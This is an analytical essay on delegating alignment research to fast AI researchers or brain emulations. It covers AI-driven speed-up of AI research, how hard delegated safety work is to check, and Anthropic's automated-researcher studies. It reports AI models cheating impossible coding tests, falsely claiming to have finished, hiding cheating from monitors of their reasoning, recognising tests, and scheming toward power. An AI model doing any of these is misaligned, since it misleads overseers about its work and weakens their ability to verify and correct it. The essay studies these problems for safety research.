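The systems might have longer than the month. Greenblatt suggests that they could gain time by coordinating with foreign rivals or sabotaging them, by arguing for policy changes, or by sharing safety methods so that other developers act more sensibly. People might be reluctant to let AI systems do some of these things, especially sabotage.

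Their time must also cover the safety work on each more capable successor. Greenblatt describes this extra work as a tax on capability research. It could be negligible if somebody finds safety methods that keep working as AI improves, or it could take ten times as much effort as the capability research. A delegate 30 times faster than a human can do two and a half years of thinking in a month, but on the illustrative 90% figure, that month yields less than eight months of research. Greenblatt's estimate is much easier to believe if the extra safety work is small.

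### Safety research and capability research speed up together

To an emulation thinking 1,000 times faster than a human, a week-long training run would seem to take 19 years. The wait would delay its research, but it would also make AI experiments easier to supervise, because the emulation could study every stage of the run and would have plenty of time to stop it if something looked wrong.

An AI system that thinks 30 times faster than a human would have a smaller version of this advantage, since the same week would seem like seven months. But it would also be made of the technology it was supposed to keep under control. An automated alignment researcher writes code, runs training experiments and interprets the results, which are also useful skills for building more capable AI. A company that has such a researcher probably also has a much faster AI development team. Being able to run an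 emulation doesn't by itself give anyone a better way to train AI, though the neuroscience needed to make one might.

The feedback loop that worries Carlsmith most is the one in which AI speeds up capability research. Safety research has a similar loop, in which safe access to AI systems helps people handle more capable ones. But safety research may finish too late even if it speeds up just as much. Suppose that making superintelligence safe would take ten years of ordinary research, and building it would take six. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, safety takes one year and superintelligence arrives after about seven months. The gap shrinks from four years to about five months, but superintelligence still comes first. To change the order, a project has to speed up safety research more than capability research, or hold capability research back.

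As with emulations, much depends on who has the fast researchers. In the current plans, the companies that would build the automated alignment researcher are also racing to build more capable AI.

AI may speed up capability research and alignment research by different amounts. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify. This probably favours capability research, because a developer can often test a new training method by seeing whether a score goes up, while much alignment research has no such score. Greenblatt, however, expects safety work to benefit more from extra thinking, relative to extra computing power, than capability work does. Safety research could therefore speed up more if AI labour becomes abundant while chips remain scarce. The two effects conflict most in conceptual research, which needs a lot of thought and few experiments but is difficult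 to check.

### How much AI was speeding up AI research in 2026

By May 2026, AI was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, and the typical engineer there was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that the true gain in March was probably somewhat lower than the staff estimated.

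Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which measures the capabilities and risks of AI, estimated how the increase in code affected research as a whole, given that coding is only part of a researcher's job. He calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, on standard economic assumptions and if the new code was as good as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

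People can also misjudge their gains when AI changes what they choose to do. A researcher might use it to build an interactive display of her data that she would never have spent days making by hand. AI makes this task much faster, but the display may not be worth much. METR (2026) therefore surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more *value* they created with AI, rather than how much time it saved on each task. Cunningham and colleagues put the self-reported gains from this survey at 1.4 to 2 times.

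Such gains don't show whether progress will continue to accelerate. It will only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to make the next improvement come sooner, even though the easiest ideas have already been found. Cunningham and colleagues call the feedback *self-sustaining* if AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or training compute. They avoid defining the more common term, recursive self-improvement. Two of them explain in a note published by METR (2026) that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for fully autonomous growth.

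Their calculation measures capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is roughly

1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x > 0.15.

Here *x* is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point. The 6.5 comes from past data and implies that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The 1 means that efficiency has historically grown about as fast as research effort, so effort has to double with each doubling of efficiency to keep progress at the same rate. The feedback sustains itself only if 4.5 extra points at least double research effort, which requires each point to raise effort by about 15%.

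From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. If researchers' productivity rose fourfold over that period, the gain was about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by a little under half. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is increasing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

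In November 2026, METR published stronger evidence after an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the company's benchmark scores had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. Employees using the best internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with an older model. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's overall range for the speed-up, which was wider, as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI.

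A twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company can both be right. Cotra notes that AI progress depends on better methods as well as on training compute. She estimates that if compute hasn't grown any faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times faster to double overall progress. In her model, researchers' labour then has to increase by the square of that, or about four to nine times. The easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so the necessary gain may by now be about tenfold. She compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes for everyone else. Replacing each researcher with a team of ten would achieve less, because the team would have to coordinate.

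Whether Anthropic has passed the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is less clear. If the recent doubling in self-reported productivity were a true doubling of research effort, it would meet the condition as long as it came from a gain of less than about 4.5 points. But research effort includes computing power for experiments as well as employees' productivity. The rate of progress could also double and then hold steady. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone can see the acceleration, and that progress can be rapid without such feedback.

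Progress has sped up for other reasons before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. METR considered alternative explanations for Anthropic's speed-up, but outsiders can't fully check its reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, though Mowshowitz complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding too. METR's investigation also covered only one company.

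Humans still controlled Anthropic's research when METR investigated. In late November, the *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute also described people as setting research priorities and judging which ideas and results to pursue. It noted that progress could still slow down or speed up.

### The case for slowing down

Anthropic's safety policy shows how quickly preparation time can run out. The company planned to have stronger protections against theft and closer monitoring of its AI development in place by the time AI let it make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 it said it had not reached that point. By early November it said it might be about to, and Cotra thought METR's findings showed that it already had.

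If each model helps build the next one sooner, developers also have less time to test each model before they rely on it. AISI warns that faster progress could outpace people's ability to measure what AI systems can do, assess the risks and test safeguards. Carlsmith wants developers to hold back capability research even if they have a working alignment MVP, because he considers it extremely dangerous to attempt a huge amount of automated safety research during an intelligence explosion.

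The main objection is that a careful developer who slows down alone gives less careful rivals time to catch up. Anthropic says a pause by one company would mostly change who was in front. It expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too and everyone could verify it. This would require several companies in more than one country to agree, and training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later called publicly for a voluntary global slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed.

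If developers could agree on a slowdown, the extra time would help with every part of safety research, including experiments and human checking. A faster delegate helps only with the parts that can speed up. If those parts make up 90% of the research, an illustrative figure, a delegate that thinks 30 times faster than a human does about 7.7 months of ordinary research in one month. Doubling its thinking speed would raise the total to 8.7 months, while giving it a second month would raise the total to 15.4.

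## Whether the research can be checked

Human checking is one of the slow parts of safety research, because people don't read any faster when the delegate works faster. The AI plans need much more of this checking than the emulation plan did. Salamon and Shulman wrote mainly about the researcher, especially whom to copy and how to test her before giving her the work. If she was able and decent, her colleagues could treat her results as they would any good scientist's. Shulman's proposal for untrusted emulations did depend on close supervision, but it aimed to produce a person who no longer needed it.

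People rely on this sort of trust even when they think they're judging an argument on its merits. In the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one commenter points out that a human colleague's proposal may contain honest mistakes, but nobody is likely to have picked it because it looks secure and isn't. Another commenter uses rough numbers to show how much this matters. Among all texts of a certain length, perhaps 2^200 would look like promising alignment proposals to a human reviewer, and perhaps 2^100 of those would work. A system good only at finding promising texts would have one chance in 2^100 of finding one that works, and searching harder for promising texts wouldn't improve its chances.

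One objection to a similar argument was that it would apply equally to human authors. A commenter answered that a human author can review the reasoning behind her proposal and show much of it to other people, who would notice if it made no sense. An emulated author could do the same. An AI system can also write out its reasoning, but the commenter expects its real thought process to be so unlike a human's that the system would find it easier to fake a human-looking explanation than to actually reason that way.

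### Judging the work and judging its author

Carlsmith calls an evaluation *output-focused* to the extent that it examines the work itself, and *process-focused* to the extent that it examines how the work was produced. To check whether a string theory textbook is accurate, for example, someone can try to follow the physics, or look into the authors' reputations and the peer review.

Purely output-focused evaluation is rare. Carlsmith's best candidate is arithmetic. Anyone can check two proposed factors of a large number by multiplying them, no matter who found them. A solar cell is harder to evaluate this way. Engineers have standard tests, but a superintelligence might be able to build a cell that passed them all and still didn't work as intended. An engineer who trusts the tests is therefore also trusting that an ordinary company made the cell.

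Reviewers of human research usually have good evidence that the author was mostly trying to do good work and not just to impress them. Carlsmith notes that this evidence may be harder to get for an AI system, in which case people would have to judge its work better than they have ever had to judge one another's. Their record isn't encouraging. He quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI safety, had spent ten years unable to decide whether to believe him or Christiano, although both were human and, he believed, honest.

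Emulating both men would not have settled that dispute. The copies would have been trustworthy and worked much faster, but they would still have disagreed. Trusting researchers removes the fear that they are deceiving us, but someone still has to find out who is right.

### One question in three kinds of research

How hard it is to check research depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith distinguishes work that tries to improve a number, which he calls "number-go-up", from normal science and from conceptual research. A single question can involve all three, such as whether a company's AI research assistant reports honestly on its own work.

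A team could begin by giving the assistant coding tasks that it cannot complete, counting how often it claims success, and looking for training that reduces the count. Almost anyone can see whether the count went down. Much capability research is this easy to check, and developers can make some alignment research just as easy to check by measuring rates of flattery or cheating.

If the number falls, the team still has to find out why. The assistant may have learned to admit failure, or it may have learned to recognise this kind of test. These explanations predict different behaviour when the team disguises the tests, and perhaps different activity inside the model. Deciding between them is *normal science*, in which people judge whether an experiment was well designed and whether the interpretation fits the other data. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model not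 to express bad intentions in its written reasoning. The training hid the model's cheating without removing it, so a team that only counted expressed bad intentions would have thought it had succeeded.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about checking this kind of work, because experiments and mathematics have let scientists agree on many questions. In some ways alignment researchers are better placed than biologists or neuroscientists, because they can inspect and alter any part of a model and repeat an experiment as fast as their computers allow. They would lose some of that advantage if the important experiments involved training large models from scratch.

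The company also wants to know whether a far more capable successor would report honestly when a lie could help it take power. Nobody can safely test this, so researchers have to argue about whether the successor's situation would differ importantly from those they have tested, and about what honesty would mean for a system with concepts that people lack. This is *conceptual research*, in which people have to decide by thinking and arguing, without seeing the answer. Carlsmith compares it to philosophy and to forecasting the distant future, where disagreements persist much longer than in the sciences.

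Carlsmith defines conceptual research by how people can check it, not by how deep it is. Einstein's theory of relativity changed the concepts of physics, but it made predictions that others could test, so Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research. A question can also change category. Researchers could test some early theoretical worries about AI deception by experiment once models were capable enough. The company's question about its successor would become easier to study once the successor existed, but the company needs at least a provisional answer before then.

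Like Greenblatt, Carlsmith expects commercial demand from fields such as cancer research to produce better ways of evaluating work that has no clear score. He is only partly reassured by this, because a company can try again after a bad training run but may not be able to after a bad safety assessment. Developers might also automate AI research long before biology, and the better evaluation methods would then arrive too late.

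Carlsmith's main hope is that AI systems could do a huge amount of experimental work on ways to check research. For example, they could test whether a debate between two AI systems leads an ignorant judge to the right answer. They could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the model to reproduce them. Philosophy is harder to test, but researchers could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and measure whether a new method helps people find them. They could also ask a model with old training data to forecast events that have since happened. Other experiments would examine the AI that produced the research, for example to see whether it is scheming.

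This is a sensible use of cheap research labour, but an experiment with planted errors only shows whether people find the sort of error someone knew how to plant. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes a more direct test in which AI safety researchers are given faulty AI output without warning to see whether they notice. If they miss simple flaws, they are unlikely to catch complicated ones. The author has since concluded that the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form, but thinks a similar approach might work.

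Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP without any major conceptual advance that they can't test, much as they could build an AI physicist without first making great advances in physics. But he accepts that somebody will still need conceptual judgement at the end to combine many different results into one estimate of the risk.

### The client who cannot judge the work

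Wentworth (2023) introduces his objection in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* with a comedy sketch. A client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can draw this, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks people who hand alignment research to an AI system will be like the client. He expects their ignorance to be the main obstacle, however good or honest the system is.

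In Wentworth's example, somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. The model writes whatever text would usually follow such a question on the internet, so its answer has nothing to do with whether the plan is good. A colleague inspects the model's internal workings and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, so their boss trusts the answer. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler.

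An ignorant client can't tell which expert is better, so trying to hire a better one doesn't solve the problem. Choosing what to reward in training is the equivalent of hiring for an AI system, and reviewers who can't tell expert work from confident nonsense will reward both. They also can't learn from mistakes they never discover. A clearer interface might prevent some errors, but its designer would have to know which errors to prevent. Wentworth therefore advises people who hope to delegate the problem of superintelligence to study it themselves first, focusing on the difficulties peculiar to systems much smarter than humans. He thinks even partial understanding would help.

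Jonathan Paulson, replying to the post, objects that this argument would also rule out delegation that plainly works. Tim Cook couldn't design every part of an iPhone, yet Apple makes them. He says AI engineers could read a machine's ideas about alignment as they already read papers from other laboratories. Wentworth answers that most successful outsourcing is easier than it looks, because the buyer could have done the work, wants a standard product, or only needs to keep up appearances. Wentworth's uncle, who is in the septic business, paid for a custom app to keep track of customers. He could see that it was slow and full of bugs, but he couldn't recognise a competent developer beforehand and couldn't afford to keep trying new ones.

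A commenter called DirectedEvolution argues that a buyer doesn't need expertise as long as success is easy to recognise. President Kennedy could have offered a prize for landing astronauts on the moon without understanding rockets, since everyone would have seen whether they landed. Louis XV couldn't have bought a smallpox vaccine this way, because eighteenth-century doctors had no standard method to test whether a treatment worked. DirectedEvolution agrees that alignment researchers also lack a reliable test. They may be worse off than the king's doctors, who could at least have tried a vaccine on a few people first.

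Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, argues much as Leike does that humans who can't recognise a good idea about alignment can't solve the problem alone either. This is a good reply to anyone who wants humans to do all the research, but it doesn't refute Wentworth's advice. Wentworth answers that people who want to outsource the problem are usually trying to avoid its hardest parts, so they understand it less well than people who work on it directly. Holden Karnofsky says this doesn't describe him, and he hardly disagrees with Wentworth about the need for human expertise. He wants people to do alignment research now, partly so that they can automate it later. He thinks that if today's researchers would solve the problem given much more time, they would have a reasonable chance of solving it with the help of many AI systems of about human ability.

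In a later review of the post, Vanessa Kosoy agrees with Leike that evaluating an idea is easier than inventing it. She thinks a very cautious project could benefit somewhat from delegation if it took one step at a time and had strong protection against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build. A reckless company, she thinks, would probably end up like the client in the sketch.

An emulation project would face Wentworth's difficulty when it chose whom to copy. Its advantage is that the candidates would already have had careers, so other experts could compare their past judgements with what happened. For research on superintelligence, however, there is little past experience to compare those judgements with.

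### How the plan could fail without scheming

Experts could be misled too. Four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) that delegating alignment research could end in disaster even if the experts are careful and no AI system is scheming.

In the plan to delegate to AI alignment researchers, developers build a series of AI systems, each more capable than the last. Humans and copies of one system, Agent N, work out how to align its successor, Agent N+1. They then produce an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate from all the evidence of how likely the successor is to be scheming. The assessment has to show a low risk and be *calibrated*, meaning that about one in a hundred of the systems given a 1% risk by such assessments is actually scheming. If the assessment is good enough, the developers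 deploy Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2.

If the researchers found no way to align the successor, they would at least know that they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with a different case, in which an assessment convinces everybody but is wrong.

This could happen because the assessment depends on *hard-to-supervise tasks*, which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A task can be vague and still be easy to supervise. Few people could define exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but they rarely fail to recognise one. It is much harder to decide what an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model implies about a large one, or which lines of research deserve more money. Even routine work involves such decisions. An AI system that tests another for bad behaviour has to choose what to look for, how to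 build the test, and how to describe the result.

Human scientists also make serious errors of judgement. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed, without good evidence, that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physics recovers from such mistakes because later experiments expose them. Psychology recovers less reliably because its hypotheses are harder to verify. In alignment research, the event that exposes a mistake could be the deployment of a misaligned system.

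AI systems already make many errors in complex work. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published in April 2026 for coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These are extreme cases, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary work. Bowkis and colleagues think such behaviour gets worse as tasks get harder, but that many of the errors are still relatively easy to catch. They worry that the errors will become harder to catch as people give AI systems work that is harder to verify.

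### Would an emulated researcher's errors be easier to catch?

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to find than errors in human research. They don't discuss emulations, so the comparisons below are inferences from what emulations are supposed to be.

**Optimisation pressure.** Developers train AI systems to produce work that human judges approve of. Where the judges are consistently wrong, training favours the mistakes they don't notice. Human scientists also want approval, and some exaggerate their results to get it, but nobody has adjusted their brains millions of times to make them better at getting it. An emulation would start with only the ordinary human tendency to seek approval. Managers could easily strengthen that tendency if they kept the altered copies whose reports they liked best, which is the kind of selection Shulman warned about.

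**Alien mistakes.** AI systems think differently from people, so they may make errors that no reviewer would expect. An AI doing alignment research might name a file `scheming_test.py`, revealing to the model being tested that it was in a test. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from clues too subtle for a person to notice, and those clues could reveal the test too. An accurate emulation would make human mistakes, which experienced reviewers know how to look for, though a damaged or heavily edited one could lose this advantage altogether. Reviewers are also likely to share some of an emulation's blind spots, as nineteenth-century physicists shared their belief in the aether, and a less human mind might question an assumption that all of them found natural.

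**Correlated research.** Copies of an AI system share their training and internal structure, so they tend to be wrong about the same things. Copies of an emulated person have the same problem. A thousand copies of one physicist would have had the same teachers and would favour the same theories, so if one found a bad argument convincing, the others probably would too. Their views would diverge as they gained different experiences, but the project might be deleting or resetting them to prevent that. A university department, whose members trained in different places and often dislike one another's ideas, would have more varied opinions. A project could emulate many different people, but it would have to scan and test each one. A company could likewise use AI models from several developers, though these also learn from much of the same text.

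AI systems can write far more papers than people can read, which pressures reviewers to hurry and leaves more results whose hidden connections somebody has to notice. Fast emulations would cause the same problem. An emulated scientist who thought 1,000 times faster than a human and wrote four papers per year of her own time would finish 4,000 in a calendar year. A human reading one paper per working day would need about 16 years to finish them.

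**Arguments that humans can't evaluate.** A solution for superintelligence might rely on concepts that humans don't have, or on patterns that an AI has learned from more data than anybody could read. An unedited emulation thinks with a human brain, so another human could in principle learn whatever she had learned. After centuries of private study, she might still be as hard to follow as a modern physicist would be for a medieval scholar. But she would remember not understanding the subject, which should help her teach it.

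Unlike AI developers, the emulation project could also solve the last two problems by using emulations as reviewers. They could read as fast as the authors wrote and keep up with new ideas. If the project had chosen them well, people could trust their verdicts as they now trust good referees. The reviewers would have to be copied from different people than the authors, since a copy of an author would be a poor critic of that author's favourite ideas. AI systems can review AI research just as quickly, but people then have to establish that the reviewers are trustworthy.

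### Ten papers and one shared assumption

Correlated errors are dangerous because they can make an assessment badly wrong even if no single paper contains a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a set of papers, say ten, that each give some evidence that the next system isn't scheming. All of them might assume the same theory of why AI assistants behave like humans. Bowkis and colleagues give no figures, so the number ten is only illustrative.

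Suppose that before reading the papers, the developers think there is a 20% chance that the system is scheming, which is odds of 1 to 4. Each paper reports a test that an honest system always passes and a scheming system passes half the time. The system passes, so each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, ten of them divide the odds by 2^10, or 1,024, and the risk falls to

(0.2 × 1/1,024) / (0.2 × 1/1,024 + 0.8) ≈ 0.02%.

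Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, and that if it is false, a scheming system would pass every test as easily as an honest one. The chance that a scheming system passes all ten is then

0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1 ≈ 0.101,

and the risk after ten good results is

(0.2 × 0.101) / (0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8) ≈ 2.5%.

This is about a hundred times the first answer, although the developers have read the same ten papers. More papers of the same kind would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would leave a risk of about 2.4%. Examining the assumption would help much more. If developers could reduce the chance that it is false from 10% to 1%, the risk would fall to about 0.3%. They could also vary their methods. If five papers relied on one assumption and five on another, each with an independent 10% chance of being false, the risk would be about 0.4%.

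In practice, the developers have no list of the assumptions behind the papers. Some assumptions are obvious, such as when two papers use the same technique to examine a model's internal workings, but researchers may not realise they are making others. The connections between papers can also change suddenly. If a new system learned to influence its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at the same time. An AI system could pick out a few important papers for people to combine, but those people would then depend on its judgement of importance.

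Readers of *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, the team's summary on LessWrong, recognised the problem from finance. One commenter gives the example of mortgage bundles, which analysts before 2008 valued using correlations from a period when house prices had only risen. Their calculations were sound as long as prices kept rising. The commenter doubts that better ways of combining the evidence would have helped, because nobody involved had a reason to question the assumption that prices would keep rising.

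Another commenter thinks that Bowkis and colleagues exaggerate the danger of overconfidence. In this commenter's view, people already trust AI research less than their own work, and will allow for errors even if they can't locate them. They might therefore learn no more from millions of AI papers than from thousands of human ones. This would be a much safer failure than believing a false assessment, but developers would lose much of the speed they wanted from AI researchers. The commenter also assumes that people will remain sceptical when a rival is close behind and they have ten papers in favour of going ahead.

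### Two proposed remedies

Since more training on human feedback would only reward these errors, Bowkis and colleagues discuss two alternatives.

One is *generalisation*, which means training the system on tasks that people can judge and relying on it to perform equally well on tasks they can't. For instance, developers who want a system to design good honesty tests for models might train it to predict the results of existing tests. The system might also learn from this what makes models honest.

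A system trained to predict how models behave in certain tests might only learn how they behave in those tests. If the tests measure honesty badly, the system will get very good at predicting a bad measure. Developers can't find out whether its training carries over to the harder task by examining its work there, because they chose the easier task to avoid judging the harder one. They would need either a theory that reliably predicted how training carries over from one task to another, or a better way of judging the harder task. Good results in areas such as writing don't settle the matter, because people can recognise good writing and reward it during training.

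A comment on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* gives an example. Suppose that in 2020 the funder Open Philanthropy wanted an AI system that would say so if its forecast of human-level AI around 2050 was groundless and rested on social conformity, but could train the system only on its own writings, not on those of critics such as MIRI. It is hard to see how the system would learn to tell Open Philanthropy that it was wrong. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* describes the same worry, that such a system would repeat its trainers' bad opinions back to them. It also questions the worry, pointing out that the trainers at least have the advantage of grading research instead of producing it.

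The other remedy is *scalable oversight*, in which AI systems help people judge work that they couldn't judge alone. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. A human might then have to judge only the one step that the whole argument depends on. Other methods, such as iterated amplification, divide a large question into smaller ones.

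Carlsmith doubts that this would be enough for the hardest work. He imagines a large team of people with no training in physics who have to evaluate new string theory research. Even if they divided it among themselves and listened to AI systems debate it, they would probably still be lost. He expects the methods to do better with research at the level of top human experts, which is all an alignment MVP has to produce.

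Bowkis and colleagues identify two more specific gaps. Some of the smaller questions still require difficult judgements. If a safety assessment cites an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model, someone has to judge how relevant that model is to the system being assessed, and experts may disagree. Dividing the question helps only if each part is easier to judge than the whole, and nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

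The other gap is in combining the answers. Most existing methods assume this is straightforward, as it is when a conclusion follows logically from its premises. But the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that may all depend on the same hidden assumption. A debate could reach the right verdict on each of the ten papers and still leave the judge believing the risk was 0.02%. Safety engineers in other industries have proposed drawing a network showing how pieces of evidence depend on one another, which might help where people know about the connections.

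Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having AI systems periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its findings, so that people have fewer papers to read and fewer connections to trace. Researchers could test all these methods by trying them on problems that experts have solved but the reviewers haven't, or by hiding errors in a collection of papers and seeing which ones the reviewers find. Both tests require someone who already knows the answers. According to the team, people can for now reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than humans, and these models' misbehaviour is often easy to spot because their intentions appear in their written reasoning.

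## What automated alignment researchers have achieved so far

AI agents can already make rapid progress on alignment problems when a computer can score each attempt. They have done much worse on research questions where they had to judge for themselves whether their answers were good. Most of the evidence for their success comes from two studies that Anthropic published in 2026.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

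In their weak-to-strong study, Wen and colleagues used a weak model to stand in for a human supervising a more capable AI system. The weak model labelled examples, some incorrectly, and a model eight times its size learned from those labels. In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The agents had to find a training method that would make the larger model outperform the weak one.

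The researchers measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)

The best score is the student's accuracy when it learns from correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best score is 80%. A student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap, so the method's result is 0.5. With these invented figures, the human researchers' result of 0.23 would mean about 65% accuracy, and the agents' 0.97 would mean about 79%.

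Two members of the team spent seven days tuning four published methods to reach their result of 0.23. Nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, then worked for five days, or about 800 hours in total. Each had its own workspace and could post results and code to a shared forum. The agents organised their own research, and did worse when the team imposed a fixed workflow. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, puts the cost, including model training, at about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work.

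The agents had advantages besides ability. If the two people worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours in total, about a seventh of the agents' time. The people were adjusting existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many predictions for scoring as they liked, which let them use the data behind the final score to guide their search, so their best method would probably score lower than 0.97 on new data.

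The team then applied two of the agents' methods to new tasks, in which the models judged solutions to maths and coding problems. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was about twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths but worsened the results on coding. It relied heavily on the larger model's first guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

Wen and colleagues tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's normal training system, and it produced a gain of half a point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, not the one that scored 0.97. They suspect they used too simple a way of extracting the larger model's opinions. They also think the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given,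 which would make weak results like this common.

The researchers could at least understand the agents' ideas. One was to ask the larger model the same question in several ways, use the answers to estimate which of the teacher's labels were wrong, and correct them. Another was to keep only the half of the training examples whose labels best fitted the larger model's internal representation of the data, an idea the researchers found rather alien. Even so, understanding and checking the agents' solutions took the researchers far less time than coming up with them would have. This supports Leike's view that evaluation is easier than generation, although the researchers could already tell from a score which ideas were worth reading.

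### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen and colleagues gave agents ten problems instead of one and took more care to find out whether the improvements would carry over to other tests. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and counting them gives a rough measure of its size. The work on each failure went as follows:

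1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five other agents each chose a training method and wrote a short paper describing it, before seeing any results.
3. Another copy of Claude checked the code. It rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The approved program trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, the type of chip used for AI.
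5. A separate program scored the model, and the agents shared the results and tried again.

The agents continued for up to 48 hours, or until they stopped making progress. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and a method's score on each was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and perfect behaviour. The researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, which rewards improvement on all the benchmarks. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would average 60% but have a geometric mean of zero. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

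| Failure | Behaviour the agents tried to reduce | Share of gap closed | Size of the larger model used to check the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored | 96% | 2 times the original |
| Deception | Stating a known falsehood under pressure | 82% | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output | 79% | 2 times |
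| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group affect the answer | 60% | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly | 57% | 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions to gain an unnecessary advantage | 41% | 4.7 times |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source doesn't support | 40% | 2.7 times |
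| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% | 2 times |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's false belief | 26% | 2 times |

These percentages come from the benchmarks that the agents were trying to improve. Each failure also had a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the top-scoring method did better than no training on all ten of these. The gains also carried over to the larger models, which had up to 14 billion parameters. In a separate experiment, agents worked for a week on models of 32 and 72 billion parameters and reduced all ten failures together.

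The researchers used the hidden benchmarks to decide which methods to test further, so the cleaner evidence comes from a set of audits that played no part in that choice. The audits used Petri, a tool that acts out conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The agents' methods reduced bad behaviour in these audits for almost every failure and conversation length. Variety in the benchmarks was important for this success. When agents worked on only one benchmark, their results didn't generalise.

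The methods may still have reduced the model's capabilities somewhat. The capability check rejected a method only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score lay below the original score, so a method that caused a small loss could pass. The paper's earlier version said that the methods preserve capability, but Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) say in the revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, that they "largely" preserve it. The new title also drops "reliably". The team did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a commercial model might well receive.

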